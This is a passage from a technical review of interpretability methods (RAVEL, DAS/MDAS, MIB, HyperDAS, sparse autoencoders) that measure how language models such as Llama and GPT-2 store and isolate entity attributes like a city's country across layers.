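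Disentangle(A, F) = ½ (Cause + Iso)

Cause is thus the share of exchanges in which the target attribute takes the source's value, and Iso is the share in which the other attributes keep their original values. The best-performing method, multi-task distributed alignment search (MDAS), had these scores for cities on the Entity split:

| Exchanged attribute | Iso | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Continent | 92.1 | 69.2 |
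| Country | 82.7 | 65.6 |
| Language | 86.4 | 51.7 |
| Latitude | 91.4 | 47.6 |
| Longitude | 93.1 | 46.0 |
| Timezone | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| Average | 89.8 | 57.1 |

The Disentangle score for cities is half the sum of the two averages, or about 73.4. The same calculation gives 60.8 for Nobel laureates, 49.5 for verbs, 60.9 for physical objects and 56.0 for occupations, and the overall score is the mean of the five:

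(73.4 + 60.8 + 49.5 + 60.9 + 56.0) / 5 = 60.1

The target attribute took the intended value in only 57% of exchanges. The overall score of 73.4 makes the result look better than it is, because most of it comes from other attributes staying the same, as they were supposed to.

Iso can also hide a large failure on one attribute. The score of 82.7 for country is 17.3 points short of perfect, averaged over five other attributes. This could mean that each of the five failed in about 17% of cases, or that the language attribute failed in 86% of cases and the other four never did. Finding out which attributes interfere with each other requires the separate scores for each pair.

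### How each method chooses a feature

All the methods work on the same vectors of 4,096 numbers, taken at the last token of the entity's name. They differ in the coordinates they use and in how they choose which coordinates to exchange.

Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the vectors so that the first coordinate captures the most variation, the second captures the most of what remains, and so on. It uses no labels, so it doesn't identify which coordinates concern the country. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the new coordinates, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. They then exchanged the coordinates whose weights exceeded a threshold. These were largely the leading coordinates, which capture the biggest differences between vectors, whether or not those differences concern the attribute.

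RAVEL applied the same selection procedure to the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It trained one autoencoder per entity type on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, with a dictionary of 16,384 features.

An ordinary probe finds one way to read the country and may miss others. The relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP) is meant to find them all. It removes a subspace from the vectors and trains a classifier to predict the country from what remains, while adjusting the subspace to make the classifier fail. If the classifier ends up failing, the subspace should contain all the linearly readable information about the country, and the researchers exchange this subspace. But the training does not check whether the model's answers depend on it.

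Differential binary masking (DBM) does train on the model's answers. It keeps the vector's original entries and learns which of them to exchange. For entry i, with a learned number mᵢ,

new entry = (1 − sᵢ) · base entry + sᵢ · source entry, where sᵢ = σ(mᵢ/T)

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Gradually lowering T pushes each sᵢ towards 0 (keep) or 1 (exchange). The training objective rewards the source's value for the target attribute and penalises large masks. DBM can select only whole entries, so it can't separate two attributes that share entries.

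### DAS and MDAS

Distributed alignment search (DAS) removes that restriction by learning a rotation. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) explain the idea with a tiny network that computes "p and q", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The network rotates the point (p, q) by 20° to get the values of two neurons, then outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8, which is correct in all four cases.

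With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the neuron values are (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28). Giving the base the source's value of p should make both inputs true, so the network should output "true". But copying the first neuron's value gives (0.60, 0.94), whose sum is 1.54, and the network still outputs "false", because p is represented across both neurons. Copying works if the neuron values are first rotated back by 20°, because the coordinates are then p and q themselves. Copying p then gives (1, 1), rotating forward again gives a sum of 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

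In a language model, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns it from examples. In the version that Huang and colleagues used, the feature is a subspace of k dimensions, given by a matrix W with k rows of length one at right angles to each other. The exchange is

h_new = h_E + WᵀW(h_E′ − h_E)

where h_E and h_E′ are the two entities' vectors. The product WᵀW keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace. The model's own weights stay fixed, and training adjusts W until the model gives the source's value for the target attribute.

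This objective takes no account of side effects. A subspace that transfers everything about Tokyo would satisfy it, since the country would change as intended. MDAS, which Huang and colleagues introduced, adds a term for every other attribute:

L_MDAS = L_Cause(A) + 1/(n − 1) · Σ L_Iso(B), summed over every other attribute B

L_Cause is large when the model doesn't give the source's value of A, and L_Iso is large when it doesn't give the base's original value of B. Huang and colleagues tried subspaces of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions and kept the one that did best on the development data, which for most attributes was one of the larger sizes. A 2,048-dimensional feature takes up half of the vector's dimensions, so picturing it as a single direction for the country would be misleading. However, Huang and colleagues also report high scores for MDAS with features that take up only about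 4% of the dimensions.

When the subspace is learned from the model's output, an exchange may change the answer through a dormant pathway, a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is less likely in the residual stream, where RAVEL makes its exchanges, than inside a feed-forward layer. In GPT-2, a feed-forward layer compresses 4d numbers into d, so at least 3d directions in the larger set cannot affect its output. Inputs can still differ along these directions, and an exchange can use those differences to activate a dormant direction. The residual stream's structure doesn't guarantee such directions. Good results on unseen cities would still not rule out a dormant pathway, because the same pathway could work for those cities too.

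### Overall scores

Huang and colleagues scored cities at layer 16 and the other types at layer 7. MDBM adds the same terms to DBM that MDAS adds to DAS.

| Method | What guides the choice of feature | Entity | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | Nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | Variation, then attribute labels | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | Reconstruction, then attribute labels | 48.6 | 46.8 |
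| RLAP | Attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DBM | Answers after exchange | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| MDBM | Answers after exchange, all attributes | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | Answers after exchange | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | Answers after exchange, all attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Full replacement transfers every attribute at once, so even if it always worked, it would score only about 50, with Cause at 100 and Iso close to zero. An exchange that changed nothing would score roughly the same. PCA does no better than full replacement, as expected if it mostly selects the biggest differences between entities.

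Methods with similar scores can fail in opposite ways. On cities in the Entity split, the SAE scored 52.8 and DBM 56.8. The SAE usually left the other attributes alone (Iso 81.9) but seldom changed the target (Cause 23.7). DBM changed the target more often (Cause 61.0) but disturbed the others about half the time (Iso 52.6). MDAS leads because its gain in Iso outweighs its loss in Cause. Compared with DAS on cities, it scored 16 points lower on Cause and 38 points higher on Iso.

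The ranking also reflects how closely each method's training resembles the test. MDAS trains on the same kind of exchange that the benchmark tests for, while PCA and the SAE learn their coordinates without labels. A low score for the SAE may mean that its dictionary lacks a country feature, or that a classifier was a poor way to find that feature.

In the Entity split, DAS narrowly beat MDAS on physical objects (61.1 against 60.9) and more clearly on verbs (51.8 against 49.5). When Huang and colleagues exchanged the DAS feature for the past tense between unseen verbs, the past tense changed as intended in 92.0% of cases, but the other attributes stayed the same in only 11.9%. The exchange seems to have replaced the verb itself. With MDAS, the other attributes stayed the same in 88.4% of cases, but the past tense changed in only 1.2%. The model may have no separate feature for the past tense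 at the verb, and may instead work out "sealed" and "seals" from the same stem when a prompt requires them. If so, the low score would reflect how the model works rather than a flaw in the method.

### Pairs that resist separation

For cities, Huang and colleagues also measured how exchanging each attribute's feature affected every other attribute. With DAS, exchanging any feature tended to change the continent and timezone too. For example, exchanging the continent feature changed the timezone in 62% of cases, partly because timezone answers usually begin with the name of the continent, as in "Europe/Paris".

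MDAS removed most of these side effects, but it could not isolate country from language or latitude from longitude. Language and continent can be separated, but all five supervised methods (RLAP, DBM, MDBM, DAS and MDAS) had difficulty with the other two pairs. Since these methods have different training objectives, the difficulty probably comes from the model or the data.

MDAS separated country from continent better than country from language, even though country determines continent strictly and language only loosely. Logical dependence therefore doesn't explain which pairs are difficult. Neither does correlation, since latitude and longitude are hard to separate but only weakly related. The form of the answer may matter more. Latitude and longitude are both numbers, and the model may represent them in overlapping subspaces. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later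 method learned very similar subspaces for the two in Llama3-8B. Language may be hard to separate from country for a different reason. If the model derives the language from the country at a later layer or token, any exchange that changes the country will also change the language.

A high Iso score for language can also be misleading. In the Entity split, switching from DAS to MDAS raised Iso from 36.3 to 86.4 but lowered Cause from 74.0 to 51.7, the largest drop for any city attribute. In the Context split, MDAS had a Cause score of only 20.0. At least on new prompts, much of the apparent isolation comes from exchanges that fail to change the language.

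In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined this failure in Llama-3.1-8B, where an MDAS feature for language gave the intended result in only 14.3% of held-out exchanges. They grouped cities whose features could be exchanged in both directions with the right result. Exchanges worked about 98% of the time among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones, but rarely among the rest. They conclude that MDAS isolates language by collapsing it into a few clusters. However, when both cities are English-speaking, the right answer after the exchange is still "English", so a feature that barely changed anything would produce the same clusters.

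### The depth curve for "country"

Huang and colleagues also trained MDAS features for the country attribute at different layers of Llama2-7B and tested them on unseen cities. Features from the early layers did not carry over to these cities, so Cause was low. From layer 8 of 32 (relative depth 0.25), Cause was fairly high, but Iso was only about 0.5. Iso rose to about 0.8 at layer 16 (relative depth 0.5), where the Disentangle score was highest. The rise in Iso alone would have added 15 points to the Disentangle score if Cause had stayed constant.

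The peak comes later than Hochman and colleagues' results might suggest. They found that Llama 3.1 8B needed only its early layers to process most entities, but their test used the whole vector. A vector may contain enough information to produce the right country several layers before any part of it can be exchanged without changing the language.

### What a probe reads at layer 7

As part of the RLAP experiments, Huang and colleagues measured how well a linear probe could predict each attribute from the layer-7 vector at the last entity token. These are some of the accuracies on the development data:

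| Attribute | New entities | Known entities, new contexts |
|---|---|---|
| City: continent | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| City: country | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| City: timezone | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| City: language | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| City: latitude | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| City: longitude | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Laureate: field | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Laureate: birth year | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Object: biological category | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Verb: past tense | 0.00 | 1.00 |

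For known entities, accuracy was at least 0.99 on all 23 attributes in the benchmark. A probe can achieve this by learning which label goes with each entity, so the right-hand column shows only that the vectors identify the entity. It is not evidence that the model represents the country or a laureate's birth year at layer 7.

The results for new entities are more informative because an accuracy of 0.78 with 158 possible countries suggests that the layer-7 vectors carry information about the country that is common to many cities. Some of this accuracy could come from spelling, but the comparison doesn't include an untrained model to show how much.

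Every verb has its own past tense, so the right label for an unseen verb was usually absent from the training data, and the probe could not choose it. Its zero for the past tense therefore does not show that the information is missing. At the same layer, exchanging the DAS feature changed the past tense of unseen verbs in 92% of cases. An exchange doesn't need a list of labels, because the model's later layers produce the answer.

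Both kinds of test failed for birth years. Many laureates share a birth year, so the probe could in principle have predicted it for new laureates, but its accuracy on them was 0.01. No method reported for the Entity split changed the birth year in more than 2.3% of exchanges. The model may not have retrieved the birth year by layer 7, or it may use earlier tokens of the laureate's name, which the exchanges left in place.

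### Do attributes separate with depth, or become easier to learn?

Huang and colleagues interpret the depth curve as evidence that the model gradually disentangles a city's attributes. This fits the account in which early feed-forward layers enrich the entity's vector. At first, the vector mainly identifies the city, and later layers use that identity to look up the country, the language and other attributes, so exchanging the vector at this stage changes them all. Separate subspaces become available as the model adds more explicit information about each attribute.

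A feature that appears to represent the country at layer 8 might therefore still hold much of the city's identity. Geiger and colleagues found something similar in a model trained to judge whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Using DAS, they found a feature that behaved perfectly as a representation of entailment, but they could break it down into representations of the two words. In RAVEL, a feature that held the city's identity would score high on Cause and low on Iso. The layer-8 results seem to partly fit this pattern, with fairly high Cause and an Iso of 0.5.

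But attributes may already be separate in early layers, in a form that MDAS can't find. MDAS was trained on roughly 400 cities, and a 2,048-dimensional subspace has more than eight million adjustable numbers. It could therefore fit the training cities without finding a feature that all cities share, and such overfitting would explain the low Cause on unseen cities. The country might also be separable at layer 5 only by a nonlinear method, in which case no rotation would isolate it. The probe results make early separation more plausible, since a linear probe could already predict the country of most unseen cities at layer 7. But they don't prove it, because the later layers may not use the information that the probe reads.

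Training on more cities would help distinguish the two readings. If scores in the early layers then rose greatly, the curve would partly reflect how hard the feature is to learn. A curve for the Context split would also help, because that split tests MDAS on cities it has already seen. If MDAS still failed to separate their attributes in the early layers, overfitting would be a much less likely explanation.

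Iso can also rise for a reason unrelated to either reading. Once attention has carried the language from "Paris" to a later token, changing it at "Paris" no longer affects the answer, so the language looks well isolated. A high Cause score for country shows that the model still depends on the country at that site, but the model may retrieve other attributes at an earlier layer. Comparing MDAS with full replacement at each layer would help show whether this explains a high Iso. If full replacement at layer 16 still changed the language nearly every time, an Iso of 0.8 for the country feature would be good evidence that MDAS had separated country from language.

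The size of the subspace also affects the curve. Exchanging more dimensions generally raised Cause and lowered Iso, so the two scores at a single layer partly reflect where a particular feature falls on that trade-off. A better comparison would plot both scores at every layer for several subspace sizes.

The curve is fairly good evidence that, by the middle of Llama2-7B, a linear feature can change the country of an unseen city with limited side effects. It is weaker evidence that the attributes are entangled in the earlier layers. The published curve covers only one attribute in one model, and the test scores come from single runs. Other city attributes, or the attributes of laureates or objects, might peak at different layers. Results from other models also point to the middle layers. Sun and colleagues found that MDAS did best on city attributes near layer 15 of Llama3-8B, and Mueller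 and colleagues found that DAS picked up a meaningful signal for country in the middle layers of Gemma-2 2B.

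## Attribute isolation on later benchmarks and models

RAVEL's published depth curve covers one attribute in Llama2-7B. Mueller and colleagues included part of RAVEL's city data in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) and tested every layer of two newer models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

### MIB's test of a hypothesised algorithm

MIB's causal variable localization track starts from what Mueller and colleagues call a causal model, an algorithm that the language model might implement. For cities, the algorithm identifies the city and the requested attribute, looks up the city's continent, country and language, and outputs the requested one. A researcher then proposes an alignment, which pairs a variable in the causal model with a feature at some site in the language model.

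To test the alignment, the researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm and the language model. Suppose the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the aligned variable is the country. Swapping in Tokyo's country changes the algorithm's variable from France to Japan, but the algorithm still outputs "Europe" because the prompt is about the continent. If the language model also still outputs "Europe" after the researcher swaps the aligned feature, the two agree. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of test pairs on which they agree.

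Half of the base prompts are about the exchanged attribute and half are about another one, so this accuracy is a similar measure to RAVEL's Disentangle score. An exchange that has no effect scores about 50. MIB also trains DAS on prompts about the other attributes, so its DAS is more like RAVEL's MDAS. The subspace has an eighth as many dimensions as the residual stream.

At each layer, Mueller and colleagues tried the last token of the city's name and the last token of the prompt, and kept the better score. They left out the prompts that each model answered wrongly, about 30% for Gemma and a third for Llama.

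### Continent, country and language in two newer models

In each cell, the first number is the mean accuracy over all layers and the second is the accuracy at the best layer:

| Model | Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | DAS | 75 / 85 | 57 / 67 | 62 / 70 |
| Gemma-2 2B | Masking (DBM) | 66 / 71 | 53 / 65 | 54 / 58 |
| Gemma-2 2B | Full replacement | 48 / 62 | 49 / 57 | 45 / 56 |
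| Llama-3.1 8B | DAS | 75 / 83 | 58 / 64 | 63 / 70 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Masking (DBM) | 68 / 80 | 53 / 59 | 58 / 64 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Full replacement | 53 / 62 | 47 / 53 | 47 / 57 |

DAS did best throughout, and its scores barely differ between the two models, although one has four times as many parameters as the other. Continent was the easiest attribute to isolate, but it has only six values, so two cities are often on the same continent. An exchange between them that changes nothing may then count as a success.

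Country was the hardest attribute for DAS. At its best layer in Gemma, DAS scored 67 for country, only a third of the way from 50 to a perfect 100. Masking scored 65 for country and 58 for language at its best layer in Gemma. This is one of the exceptions to Mueller and colleagues' statement that every method they tested did worse on country than on the other two attributes.

The gap between the methods also depends on whether mean or best-layer scores are compared. For continent in Gemma, DAS leads masking by 9 points on the mean and by 14 at the best layer. For country, it leads by 4 points on the mean and by 2 at the best layer. Judged only by the best-layer scores for country, learning a rotation seems to have almost no advantage over selecting whole entries of the vector.

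Mueller and colleagues also published layer-by-layer scores for the country attribute in Gemma. The depth at which DAS worked depended on the second prompt. When that prompt was a request for an attribute, DAS did well in layers 18 and 19 of 26, a relative depth of about 0.7. When it was a sentence from Wikipedia, scores were generally lower, and a meaningful signal appeared in the middle layers at the last token of the city's name. The Wikipedia result is closer to the Llama2-7B peak, which was at a relative depth of 0.5.

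Full replacement did poorly at the last token of the prompt in the later layers, probably because the vector there already holds an answer. Suppose the base prompt is a request for the country of Paris and the second prompt is a request for the language of Tokyo. Replacing the whole vector at the last token would produce "Japanese", but the algorithm's answer is "Japan". To succeed there, DAS has to separate Tokyo's country from the request for its language.

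### Multiple choice as a contrast

In MIB's multiple-choice task, the model reads a statement such as "A box is brown", a question about the box's colour, and four lettered options. The proposed algorithm finds the position of the right option, then looks up its letter.

Suppose the right option is the fourth in the base prompt, lettered D, and the second in the second prompt, lettered Q. Exchanging the position should make the model answer B, the letter of the base prompt's second option. Exchanging the answer letter should make it answer Q.

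DAS isolated the position in the middle layers, first at the letter of the correct option and then at the last token of the prompt. It isolated the answer letter at nearly every layer. These are the scores for Gemma-2 2B:

| Method | Position, mean / best | Answer letter, mean / best |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 / 93 | 95 / 97 |
| Masking (DBM) | 63 / 84 | 84 / 99 |
| Full replacement | 44 / 77 | 61 / 100 |

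Full replacement gets a perfect score for the answer letter at its best layer, but this doesn't show that the method found anything, because an exchange at the last token in the last layer replaces the prediction itself.

The position moves from one token to another, which fits the proposed algorithm. The flat curve for the answer letter is less informative because the letter is printed in the prompt, so the vector at that token identifies it before the first layer. In contrast, the model has to look up a city's continent. Mueller and colleagues also gave DAS half of the residual stream's dimensions for the letter but only 16 dimensions for the position. This choice could explain part of the difference between the two curves.

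The training set is also small, with about 110 questions. But DAS gave similar results on a set of school science questions with 2,251 training examples. In Gemma, it averaged 88 for the answer letter and 76 for its position, so the higher score for the letter probably isn't due to the small dataset.

### Learning which token to change

MIB's baselines try two tokens, and RAVEL's exchanges used only one. HyperDAS, the method that Sun and colleagues developed, learns which tokens to use. It relies on a hypernetwork, a second neural network whose outputs configure the exchange. Sun and colleagues applied it to Llama3-8B in four steps:

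1. The hypernetwork reads a description such as "the country of a city", along with the vectors that Llama3-8B produces on the base and source prompts.
2. It pairs tokens from the two prompts, such as "nna" at the end of "Vienna" with "Paris".
3. It computes a vector v, which adapts a shared set of directions R′ to the attribute: R = R′(I − 2vvᵀ/vᵀv), where I is the identity matrix.
4. It exchanges the subspace R between the paired tokens.

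The formula in step 3 is a reflection, which keeps the directions at right angles to each other. The exchange therefore works as in DAS, here with 128 of 4,096 dimensions. The researcher still chooses the layer and must train a new hypernetwork for each layer being compared.

In the version that Sun and colleagues call asymmetric, the hypernetwork may read from one position in the name and write to another. The symmetric version encourages it to treat the base and source prompts alike. With a separate hypernetwork for each type of entity, they scored as follows on RAVEL:

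| Method | Cities, Cause / Iso | Verbs, Cause / Iso | Disentangle, all five types |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 55.8 / 77.9 | 74.3 / 79.6 | 76.0 |
| HyperDAS, asymmetric | 70.8 / 93.9 | 93.0 / 98.9 | 84.7 |
| HyperDAS, symmetric | 76.9 / 90.9 | 42.3 / 82.9 | 76.9 |

In RAVEL, MDAS had a Disentangle score of only 49.5 for verbs at layer 7 of Llama2-7B, which could mean that the model has no separate feature for the past tense. In Llama3-8B, however, MDAS scored about 77 for verbs at the best layer between 10 and 15. The low score in RAVEL may therefore be due to the choice of layer or the older model, although other details of the two experiments may also differ.

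HyperDAS's overall gain over MDAS depends heavily on being able to read and write an attribute at different token positions. For three-token city names, the asymmetric version usually read the attribute from the last token of the source city and wrote it to the second-last token of the base city. If a model holds the country at one position in the name, researchers should be able to read and change it there. The symmetric version used the last token for both reading and writing. It outperformed MDAS on cities, but its average over all five entity types was less than a point above that of MDAS.

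On cities, HyperDAS beat MDAS at every layer that Sun and colleagues tested, but both peaked around layer 15. The peak in MDAS therefore isn't just a result of always making the exchange at the last entity token.

HyperDAS read from the source city's name at layers 7, 15 and 29, but where it wrote in the base prompt varied with depth. It wrote to scattered positions at layer 7, mostly to the city's name at layer 15, and often to punctuation in JSON-formatted prompts at layer 29. By layer 29, the model has probably stopped using the vector at the city's name, so an exchange can change the answer only at a later token. A successful exchange at a bracket would be weak evidence that the bracket normally holds the country.

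Sun and colleagues guard against such false positives by hiding from the hypernetwork which attribute the base prompt requests. If the hypernetwork could see the request, it could skip the exchange whenever the requested attribute is not the target, and get a high Iso score without isolating anything. They also penalise the hypernetwork for pairing one source token with several base tokens, and they allow only one-to-one pairs during testing.

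An experiment on occupations showed why the last rule matters. The hypernetwork copied the source entity's vector to most tokens of the base prompt when there was no penalty, and blended the vectors of many tokens when the penalty was too strong. Both versions scored about 94 on Disentangle when Sun and colleagues allowed weighted mixtures, but neither worked properly with one-to-one pairs. The hypernetwork is still more flexible than MDAS, because it receives both cities' vectors at every layer and can use a different subspace for each pair.

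### Non-linear training in the BlackboxNLP task

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a competition based on MIB. One team entered the causal variable track, with two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a small feed-forward network and then through tanh, a function that squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The other uses only tanh. These are the mean and best-layer scores for cities in Llama-3.1 8B:

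| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 / 83 | 58 / 64 | 63 / 70 |
| DAS with tanh | 84 / 89 | 70 / 79 | 72 / 79 |
| DAS with feed-forward network and tanh | 83 / 89 | 70 / 78 | 72 / 79 |

The improvement is large, and country is no longer clearly harder to isolate than language at the best layer. Some of the difficulty with country in MIB's original results therefore probably came from how DAS was trained. Mueller and colleagues had acknowledged that they didn't search exhaustively for good settings.

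The feed-forward network seems to add little, since the simpler version did equally well on cities. Arad and colleagues also say it operates only during training. If the exchange at test time is linear, the extra steps may have helped DAS find a better linear subspace, and the gain would not be evidence that Llama represents these attributes non-linearly.

Differences between layers persisted. For country, the best layer scored 6 points above the mean with DAS and 9 points above it with the tanh version. Arad and colleagues nevertheless warn that an expressive featurizer can learn a variable that the model doesn't use, and they call for further controls.

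### What an unrestricted featurizer can fit

MIB accepts any invertible function as a featurizer. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this freedom can make the test meaningless. Under certain assumptions, given any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it, some featurizer aligns the two. The main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that, at every layer, each possible output can be produced by some vector.

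Together, these assumptions allow the featurizer to carry out the algorithm's computation itself. If the vector at a layer identifies the input, a sufficiently powerful function can compute from it whatever the algorithm would compute, then produce a vector that leads to the required output. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem establishes that such a function exists, but not that researchers could learn it from limited data.

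They therefore tried to learn one, first for a three-layer network that checks whether two comparisons give the same result:

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)

They looked for variables that hold the results of the comparisons in brackets. With linear featurizers, accuracy fell substantially in the last of the three layers, which would have suggested that the variables are much harder to find there. With a ten-layer invertible network as the featurizer, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers. On a network with random weights, their most complex featurizer still scored over 80% at the first layer.

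They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one person gives something to another. The proposed algorithm determines the order of the two names and uses it to choose the recipient. Swapping a non-linear feature at the middle layer gave perfect accuracy in untrained models of every size, although these models could not do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear featurizers rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and was nearly perfect only after full training.

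This contrast suggests that linear featurizers are more sensitive to what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear featurizers can also overstate what the model has learned, since they sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself did.

The result means that a depth curve for attributes depends on the featurizer as well as the model, just as a probing curve depends on the probe's capacity. A non-linear featurizer could take an early vector that only identifies the city and look up an attribute that the model itself looks up only in later layers.

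This objection has limits. The evidence that layer differences vanish comes from a three-layer network, and the main experiments on language models compared model sizes and stages of training at a single layer. The featurizers also failed when the training and test sentences contained different names. RAVEL's Entity split therefore guards well against the most extreme overfitting, but less well against a featurizer that learns a general way to compute the country from information in the vector.

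### Dormant pathways in linear subspaces

A linear featurizer can also mislead through the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues describe. Suppose the vectors for two cities differ along one direction, which the model ignores, and normally have the same value along another, which affects the output. Exchanging the cities' values along a diagonal between these directions can then shift the vector along the second direction and change the output.

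Makelov and colleagues found a real example in a task where the model chooses between two names. DAS found a direction in a feed-forward layer that seemed to encode the names' positions, although earlier research indicated that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They argue that such directions probably exist in every feed-forward layer between a component that writes a feature to the residual stream and another that reads it. If those components were at layers 5 and 15, DAS might appear to find the feature in all the feed-forward layers between them, and the depth curve would show a broad plateau even if none of those layers processed the feature.

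Alternatively, these layers may contain two real representations of the feature whose effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs. Zhengxuan Wu and others disputed the "illusion" argument in a 2024 reply, which Sutter and colleagues cite among the counterarguments to recent criticism of these methods.

A genuine feature can also include a direction that later layers ignore, so finding such a direction is not enough to establish an illusion. Suppose that the model represents Paris as (1, 1) and Tokyo as (−1, −1), and that later layers use only the second number. An exchange along the diagonal turns Paris into (−1, −1), exactly the vector for Tokyo. Changing the first number has no effect, but the model normally uses the second to distinguish the cities. Researchers therefore also have to check whether, in ordinary runs,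 the cities have different values along the direction that affects the output.

The objection is weaker for MIB's city task and HyperDAS, which, like RAVEL, swap parts of the residual stream. In the same name task, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a residual-stream direction that passed further tests of its role in the computation.

Another check is to compare replacing only the subspace with replacing the whole vector. In the dormant case, replacing the whole vector has no effect, while exchanging only the diagonal changes the answer. This comparison needs a separate score for the target attribute, because MIB's combined accuracy for full replacement is about 50 whether it transfers every attribute or none. The combined accuracy therefore can't distinguish a layer where full replacement changes the answer from one where it has no effect.

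## Sparse autoencoders trained at different layers

DAS and its variants learn features from labelled exchanges, so researchers must choose an attribute before training. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from a layer's vectors alone, and its features are meant to work for any attribute. If an SAE isolates a city's country poorly at some layer, the model may not separate the country from other attributes there, or the SAE may have missed a separation that exists.

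### Training and reconstruction error

To train an SAE, researchers run the model on a large body of text and save the vectors at one layer. The autoencoder converts each vector h into a longer list of feature activations z, and then converts z back into an approximation ĥ:

z = ReLU(W_E h + b_E)

ĥ = W_D z + b_D

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each column of W_D is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. Some newer designs, called top-k SAEs, drop the activation penalty and keep only the k largest activations. The SAEs for layers 5 and 6 are separate networks, so feature 300 in one has no particular relation to feature 300 in the other.

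To exchange a feature, researchers edit z, decode it and put the result back into the model. But ĥ differs from h even without an edit, and the model's later layers have to work with whatever the reconstruction preserves. A common measure of the damage is the share of the model's prediction loss that the reconstruction recovers:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

Here H is the model's ordinary loss, H* is its loss with ĥ in place of h, and H₀ is its loss with h set to zero. If these are 2, 2.4 and 10, the reconstruction recovers 95%. This is an average over ordinary text, so it can be high even when the reconstruction loses information about which countries many cities are in.

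Researchers can avoid the damage by adding the error e = h − ĥ back after the edit. With no edit, this restores h exactly. When an edit copies features from Tokyo into the vector for Paris, however, e comes from Paris, so anything about France that the dictionary missed stays in the vector and may stop the answer from changing. In *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that adding the error back often lowered the RAVEL score by about 0.02, and they leave it out. Without the error, the model loses all the information the dictionary missed, including information about attributes that should have stayed the same.

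An SAE's features also come without labels. RAVEL used a classifier to select them, while later benchmarks keep the SAE fixed and use differential binary masking (DBM) to learn which features to exchange. This is a fairer test of SAEs because DBM selects features by their effect on the model's answer rather than by how well they predict the attribute.

### City facts in GPT-2 small

In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) tested whether public SAEs separate a city's country from its continent. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, which they number from 0 to 11. Because the model isn't very capable, they began each prompt with five worked examples. They used the 40 cities that had single-token names and whose country and continent the model knew. Pairing these cities gave 1,600 exchanges per attribute, and they reserved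 a fifth of these for testing.

The comparison covers four SAEs. Joseph Bloom's has the standard design, and OpenAI's is a top-k SAE. Apollo's two were also trained to preserve the model's output, and one of them to preserve the vectors in later layers as well. The comparison also includes masks trained over the vector's own entries (neurons), with DAS as an upper reference point. Each cell below gives the number for country, then continent. The last two columns give the percentage of city facts the model still got right with an unedited reconstruction.

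| Features | Disentangle, layer 1 | Disentangle, layer 5 | Facts kept, layer 1 | Facts kept, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 / 96 | 94 / 96 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Neurons | 71 / 72 | 73 / 72 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 / 73 | 70 / 70 | 95 / 95 | 88 / 90 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 / 45 | 64 / 62 | 56 / 47 | 77 / 86 |
| Apollo SAEs (range) | 54–59 / 52–57 | 44 / 39–40 | 1–67 / 0–35 | 83–84 / 61–76 |

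Only the OpenAI SAE matched the neurons, but probably neither separated country from continent. At layer 1, the mask for country exchanged 89% of the neurons. The country changed as intended in 96% of cases, but the continent stayed the same in only 46%. The mask for continent exchanged 12% of the neurons. The country stayed the same in 97% of cases, but the continent was right in only 48%. Replacing the whole vector for country and nothing for continent would give similar scores if nearly half of the city pairs share a continent. The OpenAI SAE's accuracies were almost identical to those of the neurons.

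The table also shows that the choice of SAE can create a trend with depth. From layer 1 to layer 5, the Bloom SAE's scores rose by about 20 points, while the Apollo SAEs' scores fell by 10 to 18. The scores for DAS and the neurons barely changed. A researcher using only the Bloom SAE might conclude that GPT-2 separates the attributes better at layer 5 than at layer 1, and one using only the Apollo SAEs might conclude the opposite. Much of the Bloom SAE's improvement probably comes from better reconstruction, since it preserved only about half of the city facts at layer 1.

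In Apollo's results at layer 1, the SAE trained to preserve later vectors kept 1% of the country facts, yet the model gave the intended country in 86% of exchanges. This is hard to explain, but the reconstruction may have been inserted differently in the two tests.

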